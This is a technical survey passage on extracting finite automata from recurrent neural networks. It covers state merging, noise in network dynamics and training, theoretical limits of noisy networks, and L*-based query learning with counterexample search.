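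Their figures on training time are more directly relevant to whether the extracted automata describe the networks. They label these numbers as errors in the table heading but discuss them as accuracies, which is the only reading that fits the rest of the paper.

| Language | Passes through the data | Network, short strings | Network, strings of length 200 | Extracted automaton, strings of length 200 |
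|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 70 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.44% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 70 | 100% | 0.78% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After 70 passes on language 4 (strings without three zeros in a row), the automaton classified every long string correctly, while the network classified fewer than 1 per cent of them correctly. The extraction therefore had perfect accuracy on those strings but fidelity below 1 per cent, and inspecting the automaton alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

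Two smaller networks, with nine neurons each, classified every short test string correctly, but the automata extracted from them scored only 93 and 98 per cent on the same strings, so the errors came from the extraction. On longer strings, these incorrect automata still made fewer mistakes than the networks. Wang and colleagues see using such automata as a possible way to process long sequences better.

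### Merging states from a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start with a prefix tree, which has a separate state for every prefix of every sample string, rather than with a few large regions. Each state of the tree holds a single state vector and has at most one successor per symbol, so the tree contains no conflicts, but it recognizes nothing beyond its sample. To generalize, the algorithm merges two states if both are accepting or both are rejecting and the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance.

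The first condition would have kept (0, 0) and (0, 1) separate in the parity network, because their outputs differ. But it compares only the two states and ignores their successors. Suppose two rejecting states have different successors on a 0, one accepting and one rejecting. After a merger, the combined state has arrows to both successors, and the automaton accepts a sample string that the network rejects. The second condition has to prevent this by allowing mergers only between vectors similar enough that their successors will also be similar.

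Merrill and Tsilivis prove that merging states by cosine similarity is safe for saturated networks, in which every unit is close to −1 or 1. Fully saturated state vectors sit at the corners of a cube. In a network of 100 units, two different corners lie at least 0.2 apart after scaling every vector to length 1. Two vectors that pass the cosine test at κ = 0.01 lie less than about 0.141 apart. If each is also within about 0.029 of its corner, both must belong to the same corner, so merging them is safe. Merrill and Tsilivis did not need to measure the saturation of their networks, because a very small κ followed by minimization worked well enough. With κ = 0.5, the algorithm merged so many states that its automaton for language 2 (repetitions of 10) accepted only the empty string.

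Merrill and Tsilivis trained networks of 100 units to perfect accuracy on the Tomita languages, built each tree from 300 strings of length 10, and repeated the extraction with five random samples. State merging found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 every time. On language 7, which allows at most four alternating runs of zeros and ones beginning with zeros, it averaged 99.62 per cent and found the correct automaton in three of the five attempts. K-means with 20 clusters and majority votes also succeeded on the first six languages but scored only 57 per cent on the seventh, where the smallest automaton it produced had a single state. Such an automaton gives the same answer to every string, as in the parity example. Merrill and Tsilivis do not trace the cause of this failure.

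More data generally helped. About 25 strings were enough to reach the correct automaton for language 5 (even numbers of both symbols), but 500 did not guarantee it for language 7.

Further training also helped, even after the network had stopped making mistakes. On language 6, where the numbers of zeros and ones must differ by a multiple of three, Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and after 20 passes through the data. It was perfectly accurate on the validation strings both times, but the later version yielded a correct automaton from far fewer strings. For languages 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued, though it sometimes jumped sharply upward. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show that a network's states are already easy to separate. However, long training did not help all of Blair and Pollack's networks.

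Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that continued training enlarges the weights, which pushes the units toward saturation. If so, their algorithm would find fewer states because the network's vectors really have moved closer together.

### Why states merge during ordinary training

Van Rossem and Saxe propose a different mechanism for the mergers in their parity network, which requires neither saturation nor regularization. Suppose two input sequences require the same output and the network already gets the first right. Because the output map is continuous, moving the second sequence's state vector toward the first's also moves its output toward the correct answer. This reduces the error, so gradient descent can pull the two vectors together even though the training objective doesn't reward having fewer states.

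To find out when the distance shrinks all the way to zero, van Rossem and Saxe treated the two vectors as free to move and approximated the output maps near them by straight lines. Two conditions came out. The two sequences must require the same outputs after every continuation in the training data, and the following inequality must hold:

C < N · G^(n − m)

N is the number of continuations in the data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. G is the factor by which the untrained update shrinks distances, and it is below 1 when the initial weights are small. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. With G = 0.5 and everything else equal, each additional symbol in the shorter sequence doubles the right-hand side. Long sequences should therefore merge before short ones, and merging should require plenty of data and small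 initial weights.

The experiments matched these predictions. Mergers appeared only above a certain sequence length, which explains why surplus states remain for short sequences. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect across a sharp boundary. Networks on both sides had fitted their training data, but those with chance accuracy had memorized a tree of sequences, while those with perfect accuracy contained a finite automaton.

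The same model explains why the tree grows before the mergers begin. A longer sequence passes through the update more times, so training moves its vector faster. Two vectors that will eventually merge can therefore move apart at first, because one moves faster than the other.

These counts depend on a cutoff. Van Rossem and Saxe treated two vectors as one state when they were closer than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of all the vectors. With such a cutoff, vectors could be counted as merged merely because all the vectors were moving closer together, but they found that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training. Networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states behaved similarly.

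The match was weaker in a one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction, where states merged in the attention matrix but not in the hidden layer. The state count was also much more sensitive to the threshold there, and any significantly larger or smaller value gave either one state or the maximum at every stage.

The theory covers only pairs of nearby vectors and leaves out noise, regularization and interactions across the whole network. It explains how ordinary training can produce separate states but does not guarantee that training will do so in a particular network.

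### Building the states into the network

Other researchers have changed the network so that it has to form separate states. In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer argue that clustering after training may come too late, because the vectors may not have formed natural groups. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth forced each vector to a corner during training, but this makes the error surface discontinuous and rules out ordinary gradient descent. Das and Mozer's system, DOLCE, adds a softer clean-up step to the recurrent loop and trains it together with the weights.

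DOLCE treats each observed vector h as one of a finite set of true states c_1, …, c_T plus Gaussian noise. From the distance between h and each c_i, the assumed noise level and the prior frequency of each state, Bayes' rule gives the probability p(i | h) that the true state was c_i. The network then replaces h by the average of the true states, weighted by these probabilities:

h̄ = Σ_i c_i · p(i | h)

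Suppose two equally common states lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the observed value is 0.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the clean-up returns 0.401, which is almost no change. If the standard deviation is 0.1, it returns about 0.00005. DOLCE ties the assumed noise to the training error, so the clean-up changes values only slightly at first and moves them to the nearest state as the error approaches zero. A second term in the training objective penalizes the number of states in use, which removes superfluous ones.

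Das and Mozer use "noise" in an unusual sense, for errors they attribute to inaccurate weights. A network with fixed weights makes exactly the same error whenever it reads the same string, so DOLCE models a deterministic deviation as if it were random. Its clean-up happens at every step, which keeps small deviations from building up over a long string. Casey's theorem requires the same kind of tolerance.

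Das and Mozer trained on 50 to 150 short strings per Tomita language and tested on 3,000 others. DOLCE made fewer errors than a plain recurrent network, a network with rigid quantization during training, and a network whose states they clustered only after training. For every method, they replaced runs that failed to converge, so the comparison doesn't show how often each method fails to learn. In early results on a noisy record of software development, which they doubted any small finite-state machine could describe, DOLCE's predictions were at least three times as accurate as a standard network's. Better predictions from a network with built-in states therefore don't show that the task has such states.

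Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, provide formal guarantees for a related design. Their network computes an ordinary update u and compares it with k learned vectors s_1, …, s_k, called centroids. The probability of moving to centroid i is

α_i = exp(u · s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u · s_j / τ)

where τ is a temperature. If two centroids score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at τ = 1 and of 0.99995 at τ = 0.1.

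In the first theorem, the network picks a centroid at random with these probabilities and uses it as the next state vector. The network is then exactly a probabilistic finite automaton, in which each state and symbol determine a fixed set of probabilities for the next state. This is because the state vector is always one of the k centroids, so the update depends only on the current centroid and symbol. In the second theorem, as τ approaches zero, one probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0, which turns the network into a DFA. This also holds if the network uses the weighted average of the centroids instead of a random choice. Both theorems apply only to networks that carry no other memory from step to step. These include simple recurrent networks and GRUs, which use gates to control the update, but not LSTMs, which also carry a cell state.

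Neither theorem applies exactly to the experiments, because Wang, Lawrence and Niepert mostly used the weighted average at τ = 1, which can take infinitely many values. In practice, the probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. They trained GRUs with 50 centroids on five Tomita languages and recovered the smallest correct DFA each time, and the network used only as many centroids as it needed. They again kept the most frequent transitions to fill in the transition table. They did not attempt languages 5 and 6, because the ordinary GRU had not learned them within an hour. In both languages every symbol affects the state indefinitely, as in parity, so the tests left out the cases that most require stable states.

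Strict discreteness also reduced accuracy. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, an LSTM with weighted-average centroids had an error rate of 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the same LSTM without them. Selecting a single centroid instead of averaging raised the error to 4.1 per cent, or 6.7 per cent when the selection was randomized. The state-regularized GRU, to which the theorems could apply, had an error rate of 13.6 per cent and had not converged after the same number of passes.

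The LSTM results show that centroids alone can be misleading. Trained on balanced parentheses nested up to 5 deep, a state-regularized LSTM made errors on 0.1 per cent of strings nested 10 to 20 deep, compared with 33.4 per cent for a plain LSTM. The state-regularized LSTM mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, and kept the nesting depth in its cell state. A transition table built from the centroids alone would contain conflicts that no way of dividing the centroids into regions could remove, because the nesting depth is stored elsewhere.

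These designs make the automaton part of the network, which solves the problem for someone who can choose the architecture. An auditor with a finished network would have to train a new one with a different update, and the extracted automaton would describe the new network. Das and Mozer, like Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, compare the modified networks with ordinary ones by their accuracy on the task, but two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Before using the new network as evidence about the old one, the auditor would have to measure how often they agree, especially on the inputs that the old one gets wrong.

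## Noise inside the network's own dynamics

When a network's state update is random, the same state vector and symbol can lead to different next states, and splitting regions can't resolve the resulting transition conflict. This randomness, which also affects later states, is called dynamical noise. Jacobsson's algorithm CrySSMEx is a good test case because it splits regions wherever it finds a conflict and stops only when none is left.

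### From one region to a deterministic machine

Jacobsson first runs the network on sample inputs and records, for every step, the state vector, the input symbol, the output and the next state vector. The user supplies a rule that turns outputs into symbols. CrySSMEx starts with a single region covering the whole state space, so its first machine has one state, and every arrow leads back to it. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

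1. For each region and input symbol, calculate how often the recorded steps led to each next region and output. If the recording contains no such step, leave the entry empty.
2. If every probability is 0 or 1, stop.
3. In each region with a mixed entry, find the symbol with the least certain outcome. Label the vectors that received this symbol by the output that followed. If the region's outputs are all certain, label the vectors by their next region instead.
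4. Average the vectors under each label, and assign every vector to the nearest average. If vectors with different labels still share a piece, split that piece again. Then join the pieces that have the same label.
5. Recount, and merge any regions that no recorded sequence of future inputs tells apart.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

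CrySSMEx succeeds on the parity recording where k-means failed, in which only one symbol in 32 was a 1. In the single starting region, the outputs 0 and 1 are equally common after either symbol, so the entropy is 1 bit. The algorithm labels each vector by the output that follows a 0, which gives (0, 0) one label and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) the other. The average vectors for the two labels are (0, 0) and about (0.97, 0.03). The vector (0, 1) is at distance 1 from the first average and 1.37 from the second, so the first cut groups it with (0, 0), as k-means did. But (0, 0) and (0, 1) have different labels, so the algorithm cuts again to separate them. It then merges (0, 1) with (1, 0), which has the same label, and stops with the two-state parity machine.

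Merging is harder to justify because of the empty entries. CrySSMEx treats two regions as compatible unless the recording contains evidence against it, so a region with no recorded outgoing steps is compatible with every other region. Region A can also be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C give different outputs. Jacobsson therefore merges two regions only if they are compatible with the same set of regions. He had no formal proof that the compatibility test works for every machine.

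### Experiments without noise

Jacobsson applied CrySSMEx to networks and to a standard example of chaos, the quadratic map x(t+1) = r · x(t) · (1 − x(t)). Depending on r, the map settles on a fixed value, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically. For the map and for the largest network, the output symbol recorded only whether the output had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

| System | Recording | Extracted machine |
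|---|---|---|
| 100 networks of two state units, trained on a^n b^n with n from 1 to 10 | 200 strings of each length | 11 states for every network |
| One untrained network of 1,000 state units | 10,000 random bits | 19 states |
| Quadratic map, r = 3.5 | 100,000 steps | 2 states |
| Quadratic map, r = 3.839 | 100,000 steps | 3 states |
| Quadratic map, six chaotic settings from r = 3.7 to 4 | 100,000 steps | No deterministic machine found, exponential growth in states |

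The a^n b^n machines took nine or ten rounds, and their eleven states match the number of counts from 0 to 10. A regular grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to produce a machine that behaved like the network, and that machine had 25 to 70 states. However, the method needed plenty of data to succeed. With only ten strings of each length, splits and merges sometimes undid each other in an endless loop. When the strings were longer than 10 and the network made complicated errors on them, the machine sometimes seemed to grow without limit.

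Jacobsson gave the 1,000-unit network random weights between −0.01 and 0.01, which make it a contracting network with a short memory. With larger weights, the extracted machine could again grow without apparent end. The experiment shows that CrySSMEx can handle a 1,000-dimensional space, but it reveals little about how many states a trained network of that size contains.

On the chaotic maps, the larger machines from later rounds usually predicted more symbols correctly before the first error, but the number of states per correctly predicted symbol rose exponentially. At r = 4, the program ran out of memory in round 15. However, chaos does not set in uniformly as r increases, and at r = 3.85 three states were enough to predict the output indefinitely.

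All these systems are deterministic, yet the intermediate machines contain probabilities. For example, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied a variant of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". After one round the machine had five states, one for each class of word the network might predict. In this machine, "woman" has a 4 per cent chance of leading to a prediction that the sentence is over, even in the middle of a sentence, where that would be ungrammatical. The network never makes this mistake on the recorded sentences. The 4 per cent appears because one region contains vectors from both the middle and the end of sentences.

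### A parity machine that slips

Real randomness can be very small at each step and still ruin a long computation. Suppose that after every update, the two-state parity machine slips into the wrong state with probability e, independently of what happened before. Let p(n) be the probability that it is in the right state after n steps. It is right after the next step if it was right and did not slip, or if it was wrong and slipped:

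p(n+1) = (1 − e) · p(n) + e · (1 − p(n))

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p(n+1) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) · (p(n) − 1/2)

Each step therefore multiplies the machine's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2e. Since p(0) = 1,

p(n) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With e = 0.01, the machine is right with probability 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.57 after 100 and 0.50 after 1,000. Cutting e to a tenth lets the machine read strings about ten times as long before its accuracy falls to the same level.

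These numbers also make fidelity harder to interpret. The clean two-state automaton agrees with the noisy machine on 57 per cent of strings of length 100. No deterministic automaton can do better, because on each such string the noisy machine gives the correct parity with probability 0.57 and the wrong one otherwise. Two runs of the noisy machine on the same string agree even less often, about 51 per cent of the time. Yet the automaton predicts a single step correctly 99 per cent of the time, so low fidelity on long strings doesn't show that the extraction went wrong.

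### Where CrySSMEx breaks down

Jacobsson did not test CrySSMEx on noisy systems, but he names three difficulties that would arise with them, and all three are present in the noisy parity machine.

A conflict caused by noise looks like one caused by a coarse partition. Suppose the algorithm has already found the Even and Odd regions. Of every 100 zeros read in Even, about 99 leave the machine in Even and one takes it to Odd. CrySSMEx labels each vector by the region it leads to and tries to separate the two groups, but all the vectors are (0, 0), so the groups have the same average and the split fails. Jacobsson's program then aborts with a warning. He remarks that identical vectors should never have different labels, because the data come from a deterministic system.

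In most noisy networks, the vectors would also vary slightly from one visit to the next. The two averages would then differ by chance, and the algorithm would split Even at an arbitrary place. On fresh data, about one zero in 100 would still lead from each half to Odd. The k-means region had almost the same conflict, 97 to 3, but splitting that region removed the conflict completely.

Noise can also prevent equivalent regions from being merged. Suppose the algorithm has put (0, 1) and (1, 0) in separate regions, although they are equivalent and both slip with probability 0.01. Each region should have about 10 slips in 1,000 recorded zeros, give or take 3, so one might have 8 and the other 13. CrySSMEx requires equal probabilities to merge regions, so it would keep these two apart, and the machine would accumulate duplicate states.

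One fix is to allow a tolerance, and Jacobsson suggests that the Kullback-Leibler distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, may be a good start. But a tolerance that merges two states with observed slip rates of 0.8 and 1.3 per cent will also merge two states whose true slip rates are 0.8 and 1.3 per cent. A tolerance also brings back the problem of the empty entries in another form, because state A can be within the tolerance of B, and B of C, while A and C are too far apart.

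CrySSMEx also has no correct stopping point, because it requires every probability to be 0 or 1 and the correct table for the noisy machine contains 0.99 and 0.01. If the recorded vectors vary slightly, it can meet this requirement only by separating the vectors at which slips occur into their own regions. A recording of 10,000 steps contains about 100 slips. A partition fine enough to separate them would reproduce the recording perfectly, but it would not predict when the next slip will occur.

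### A search that can take back a split

Jacobsson conjectures that the solution is to replace the fixed progression from each machine to the next with a search among alternative machines, either breadth-first or guided by a heuristic. The algorithm would split a state and build the new machine. If the two new states were no more predictable than the original, it could go back and try something else. To save work, the alternatives would share one partition with several versions, since most of their regions would be the same. He leaves this to future work and recommends developing it on the systems he had already studied, with controlled noise added gradually.

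The idea handles the simplest cases if the comparison uses data that was not used to make the split. Splitting the k-means region removes its conflict on fresh data too, so the algorithm keeps the split. Splitting the noisy Even region leaves a 1 per cent conflict in both halves, so the algorithm undoes the split. The check would fail on the data used to make the split, because separating out individual chance events always makes the table look more deterministic.

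Fresh data could also help distinguish chaotic systems from random ones, a problem Kolen thought was probably intractable. In Jacobsson's chaotic maps, finer partitions allowed predictions further ahead, but no partition can predict independent slips. The test would still run out of data eventually, because the number of states needed grows exponentially with the number of symbols predicted correctly.

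A split can also look useless when it is a necessary first step. For example, four groups of vectors might lie at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite groups moving to the same next region. Cutting the square in half leaves a 50-50 conflict in each half, but a second cut across the first separates all four groups and removes the conflict. This is a reason to search several steps ahead, as Jacobsson proposes, although it makes the search larger. The user would also have to decide how large an improvement counts as significant. CrySSMEx had no such settings, which Jacobsson regarded as one of its advantages.

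### What a noisy network can compute

Even a perfect extraction algorithm can find only the computations that survive the noise, and these depend heavily on the shape of the noise distribution. Suppose a network tracks parity with two states, at 0 and 1 on a line. At each step it moves exactly to the correct state, and then noise shifts the value. At the next step, the network treats any value above 0.5 as 1 and any other value as 0, so it slips when the noise carries the value across that threshold. If the noise is always smaller than 0.5 in magnitude, the network never slips. Gaussian noise can produce a shift of any size, so slips are always possible. A standard deviation of 0.215 gives a slip probability of 0.01 per step. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives about three slips in ten million steps, and the network then still has the correct parity with probability 0.78 after a million steps.

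Maass and Orponen studied this question for a broad class of systems. They define a network as recognizing a language with reliability ρ if it accepts every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ, where ρ is positive and the same for strings of every length. Their main theorem assumes that the noise is piecewise uniformly continuous. This means that the set of states divides into finitely many parts, and within each part the network has similar probability densities of landing at nearby destinations, with the same bound on the difference for every starting state. Under this assumption, the network can recognize only regular languages. The theorem allows the noise in different units to be correlated and to depend on the current state.

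Roughly, the theorem holds because noise limits the network's memory. After the network reads a string, its state vector has a probability distribution. If two strings produce nearly the same distribution, their acceptance probabilities stay close under every continuation, but reliability requires a difference of at least 2ρ whenever the correct answers differ. The two strings must therefore belong to the same automaton state. With smooth noise, only finitely many distributions can differ enough to require separate states, so finitely many states suffice.

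Maass and Orponen also identified the error in Casey's original proof of his corollary on noisy networks. The proof assumed that a closed and bounded set can contain only finitely many separate regions with an interior. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, because infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. The argument works only if the regions have a minimum size, and these intervals have none.

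Conversely, Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language, some recurrent network recognizes the language perfectly as long as noise never moves any unit by more than a bound η, which depends on the language. They also point out that noise that moves a value x to somewhere near −x can be less harmful than noise that moves it to an arbitrary nearby value, even though the first shift is much larger. The reversal is predictable, so a network can compensate for it, which it cannot do for a small shift in an unknown direction.

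Gaussian noise is worse than bounded noise. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a network with such noise cannot recognize even the language of all binary strings that begin with 0. Their theorem covers any noise with a wide support, which means roughly that from every state the noise can reach one common set of states with at least some minimum probability density. The languages that remain are those of the form

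L = E1 ∪ U*E2

where E1 and E2 are finite sets of strings and U*E2 contains every string that ends in a member of E2. For all but some short strings, the answer depends only on the last few symbols. A noisy network can therefore recognize the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0, and it can't recognize parity.

The proof generalizes the calculation for the noisy parity machine. Slipping with probability e is the same as replacing the state by a fair coin toss with probability 2e and otherwise keeping it. Maass and Sontag show that every update with wide-support noise has a similar reset, in which the next state comes, with at least some probability c, from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the present state. Each symbol then shrinks the difference between any two distributions over states by at least the factor 1 − c, which for parity is 1 − 2e. After enough symbols,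 the difference is too small to support any fixed reliability, so the answer can't depend on what came before them. For example, a parity machine with e = 0.01 can read at most 11 symbols if it has to be right with probability 0.9.

The theorem applies however small c is, because it requires the same level of reliability for strings of every length. On strings of limited length, a network with rare slips can behave like a parity machine in practice, as the example with a standard deviation of 0.1 shows. An extracted parity automaton would then describe the network well up to some length, and anyone who reports the automaton should give that length. The theorem does not cover networks without wide-support noise, which include most trained networks run on an ordinary computer.

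### Noise during training

Noise can also help extraction if it is present only during training. *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks* (Jim, Horne and Giles, 1995) analyzes eight ways to apply such noise to the weights. They differ in whether the noise is added to the weights or multiplies them, whether it accumulates, and whether the network receives new noise at every time step or once per string.

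The analysis asks what the noise does to the average training error. For noise of variance σ² that is added to each weight w afresh at every step, an approximation gives

average error ≈ (1/2) · d² + (1/2) · σ² · Σ (∂S/∂w)² + (a term proportional to d)

Here S is the output, d is its distance from the target, and the sum runs over all weights and time steps. The middle term penalizes networks whose output changes easily when the weights change. A sigmoid unit is least sensitive when its value is close to 0 or 1. Its slope is 0.25 at a value of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the squared slope is more than 600 times smaller at 0.99. The penalty therefore favors saturated units, the condition under which Merrill and Tsilivis proved that merging by similarity is safe.

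The last term matters mainly early in training, while d is large. Jim and colleagues expected it to speed up learning by favoring weights from which further changes reduce the error. They expected multiplicative noise to do less well because it also penalizes large weights, which units need in order to saturate.

They tested these predictions on the four-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. The networks had three or four state units. They were trained on strings of up to 9 symbols and tested without noise on strings of up to 12. Each setting was run 500 times. Noise improved learning speed or accuracy in every version except those in which the same noise accumulated from step to step within a string. Those versions never converged. Additive noise renewed at every step worked best. Some noise levels improved both speed and accuracy,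 but too much noise made both worse.

The experiments support the theory only indirectly, because Jim and colleagues measured training time and errors but did not report how saturated the units became or extract automata from the networks. If the explanation is right, training with noise pushes a network's states apart and makes it correct small deviations before they grow, as Casey's theorem requires of a robust network. Adding noise during training could then prepare a network for automaton extraction without building discrete states into its design.

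### When the transitions need noise

In some networks the noise is part of the computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few unobserved states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. Their simplest model had two states and switched between them with probability 0.05 at each step. One state almost always emitted the first of three symbols, and the other almost always emitted the third.

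At each step, the networks received a fresh vector of Gaussian random numbers as their only input, updated their state vectors deterministically and produced probabilities for the three symbols. Because there was no single correct sequence to copy, training compared batches of the network's sequences with batches from the model. The trained networks reproduced the model's symbol frequencies, the frequencies with which one symbol followed another, and the rate at which the output changed.

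Torre and colleagues found only a single fixed point in such a network, rather than a separate attractor for each hidden state with noise occasionally moving the network between them. When they removed the random input, the state vector moved to this point from every starting position they tried. With the input on, the noise pushed the vector outward while the recurrent connections pulled it back, and the vector circulated in one direction around a closed orbit. The orbit's size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise.

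The orbit contains slow regions, where the vector lingers and one symbol dominates, joined by fast transitions. Torre and colleagues measured the average number of steps from a given position until the dominant symbol changed. It was more than eight in the slow regions and between two and eight in the regions downstream, which they call kick-zones. A small group of "kick neurons" starts the transition after other neurons have accumulated the noise, and interventions on the network confirmed their role. They explain the mechanism as a form of stochastic resonance, in which noise of a suitable strength produces orderly behavior that the system would not show without it.

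Turning the noise off to get clean data for extraction would destroy these states. Every state vector would end at the same point, and a long recording would suggest a machine with one state. Treating the noise as an input instead makes the update deterministic, since the same state vector and random numbers always give the same result. But those numbers are continuous and almost never repeat, so they can't label the transitions of a finite machine. The remaining choice is to leave the noise out of the labels and accept random transitions, which leads to a stochastic machine.

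Even then, the number of slow regions need not match the number of states in the model. Torre and colleagues also trained networks on chains of three, four and five hidden states. These networks represented the intermediate states by changing how the output weights mapped the orbit to outputs, without adding slow regions to the orbit. For models with more varied connections, the networks formed several orbits between different pairs of slow regions.

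Such a network would also give a mixed result in Jacobsson's proposed test. Separating a slow region from its kick-zone would make the next transition more predictable, because the state vector's position affects how soon the transition comes. But some uncertainty would remain after any number of splits, because the timing also depends on future random numbers.

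## Learning from queries when the answers are unreliable

Methods that read state vectors have to decide which vectors to group together. The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, avoids this decision because it doesn't use state vectors, so it works even when the network's state can't be observed. It builds a DFA from membership queries, which test whether the network accepts a given string, and equivalence queries, which test whether a proposed DFA agrees with the network on every string and return a counterexample if it doesn't. But L* needs repeatable answers, because it makes only one membership query per string and never revises the answer.

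### How L* builds its table

L* stores the answers in an observation table. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud define this table with a row for each prefix u and a column for each suffix v. The entry is 1 if the network accepts the string uv and 0 if it rejects it. Two prefixes with identical rows have had the same results on every suffix tried so far, so L* treats them as one state. This is the Nerode criterion restricted to a finite list of suffixes.

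For the parity network, which accepts strings with an odd number of ones, the table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty string, and the entry is 0. L* then extends the row by each symbol. The string 0 gives a 0, which matches the existing row, but the string 1 gives a 1, which matches no row. The table is therefore not closed, meaning that some extension leads to a state without a row. L* adds a row for 1 and queries 10 and 11. The answers, 1 and 0, match existing rows, so the table is now closed.

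L* can now build a hypothesis automaton. Each distinct row becomes a state, and the row of the empty string becomes the start state. A state accepts if its entry in the empty-suffix column is 1. From the state for prefix u, reading a symbol leads to the state whose row matches the row of u followed by that symbol. After five membership queries, the hypothesis is the two-state parity machine.

L* never needs a counterexample to learn a language with two states. The second state must be one symbol away from the start, and one state must accept while the other rejects, so the first column already separates them. With three states, L* can need a counterexample. Suppose the network accepts strings in which the number of ones is a multiple of three. It rejects after both 1 and 11, so with one column these prefixes look the same, and L* proposes a two-state machine that rejects every string containing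 a 1. The string 111 is a counterexample. The original version of L* adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows.

The rows for 1 and 11 are still identical, but reading another 1 leads to a rejected string from the first and an accepted string from the second. The table is not consistent. This is a transition conflict between prefixes instead of state vectors, and L* resolves it by adding a column for the suffix 1:

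| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 |

The three distinct rows give the correct three-state machine. L* finds the smallest DFA for any regular language if every answer is right. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

### Who answers the equivalence query?

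Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but no single run can answer an equivalence query, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav approximate the answer with a partition of the network's state space. L* uses only the network's inputs and outputs, but the search for counterexamples reads the state vectors.

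The search explores the network's regions breadth-first, as Omlin and Giles did, and follows the proposed DFA in parallel. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, so if the network and the proposal agree, each region should correspond to exactly one state of the proposal. The search stops at either of two kinds of conflict. If the network accepts a string that the proposal rejects, or the reverse, that string is a counterexample. If one region turns up alongside two different states of the proposal, some suffix must separate the two states, because the proposal is minimal. The method appends this suffix to both strings that led to the region and runs the network on the extended strings. If the network and the proposal disagree on either one, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise the partition was too coarse, and the method splits the region.

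The parity network needs two splits. At first the whole space is one region, and the search pairs it with the Even state at the vector (0, 0). Reading a 1 leads to (0, 1) and to Odd, but this vector is still in the region paired with Even. The network and the proposal both give different answers for the two strings that lead to these vectors, so the method separates (0, 1) from (0, 0). If the cut lies halfway between them, (1, 0) falls on the same side as (0, 0). The search reaches (1, 0) when it reads a 0 from (0, 1), and the method then splits the space again. The resulting three regions have no conflicts. K-means with two clusters had put (0, 0) and (0, 1) in the same cluster.

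Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav make the split with a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary with a wide margin between two sets of points. Each split adds one region, however many units the network has. Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with a flat cut halfway between two conflicting vectors, which takes less computation.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has classified the string itself. An acceptance is less reliable, because the partition and the proposal can agree while both differ from the network. This happens easily at the start, when both are very small. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore make the first split along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 regions, and check some extra strings before accepting. When they removed these precautions, the method accepted most first proposals immediately and accuracy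 fell sharply.

### Results on networks that answer consistently

With these precautions, the method recovered the correct DFA for each of Tomita's seven languages in under a second, from networks with 50 units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav then trained 180 larger networks on 30 random DFAs with five or ten states. In every group where the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on their test strings, the extracted DFAs agreed with the networks on all sampled strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Extraction was limited to 30 seconds. A grid with two intervals per unit was given 500 seconds on the same networks and produced automata with as many as 100,000 states. In the automata from the larger networks, almost every long string still lacked a complete path. K-means did about as well as the new method on GRUs trained on the smaller DFAs, but worse on LSTMs and on the larger DFAs.

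A simpler way to look for counterexamples is to try random strings. On the Tomita languages, this also found the correct DFAs, in about ten seconds each. It did much worse on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, because a random string almost never contains correctly nested parentheses. The partition-based search produced short counterexamples from which L* learned one more level of nesting at a time. Unlike random search, it also found an unbalanced string accepted by a network that had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training samples.

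The difference was larger for a network that recognized simple email addresses and had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. The partition-based search quickly found strings that the network misclassified, such as 25.net. In 400 seconds, random search found no counterexample beyond the one address supplied at the start.

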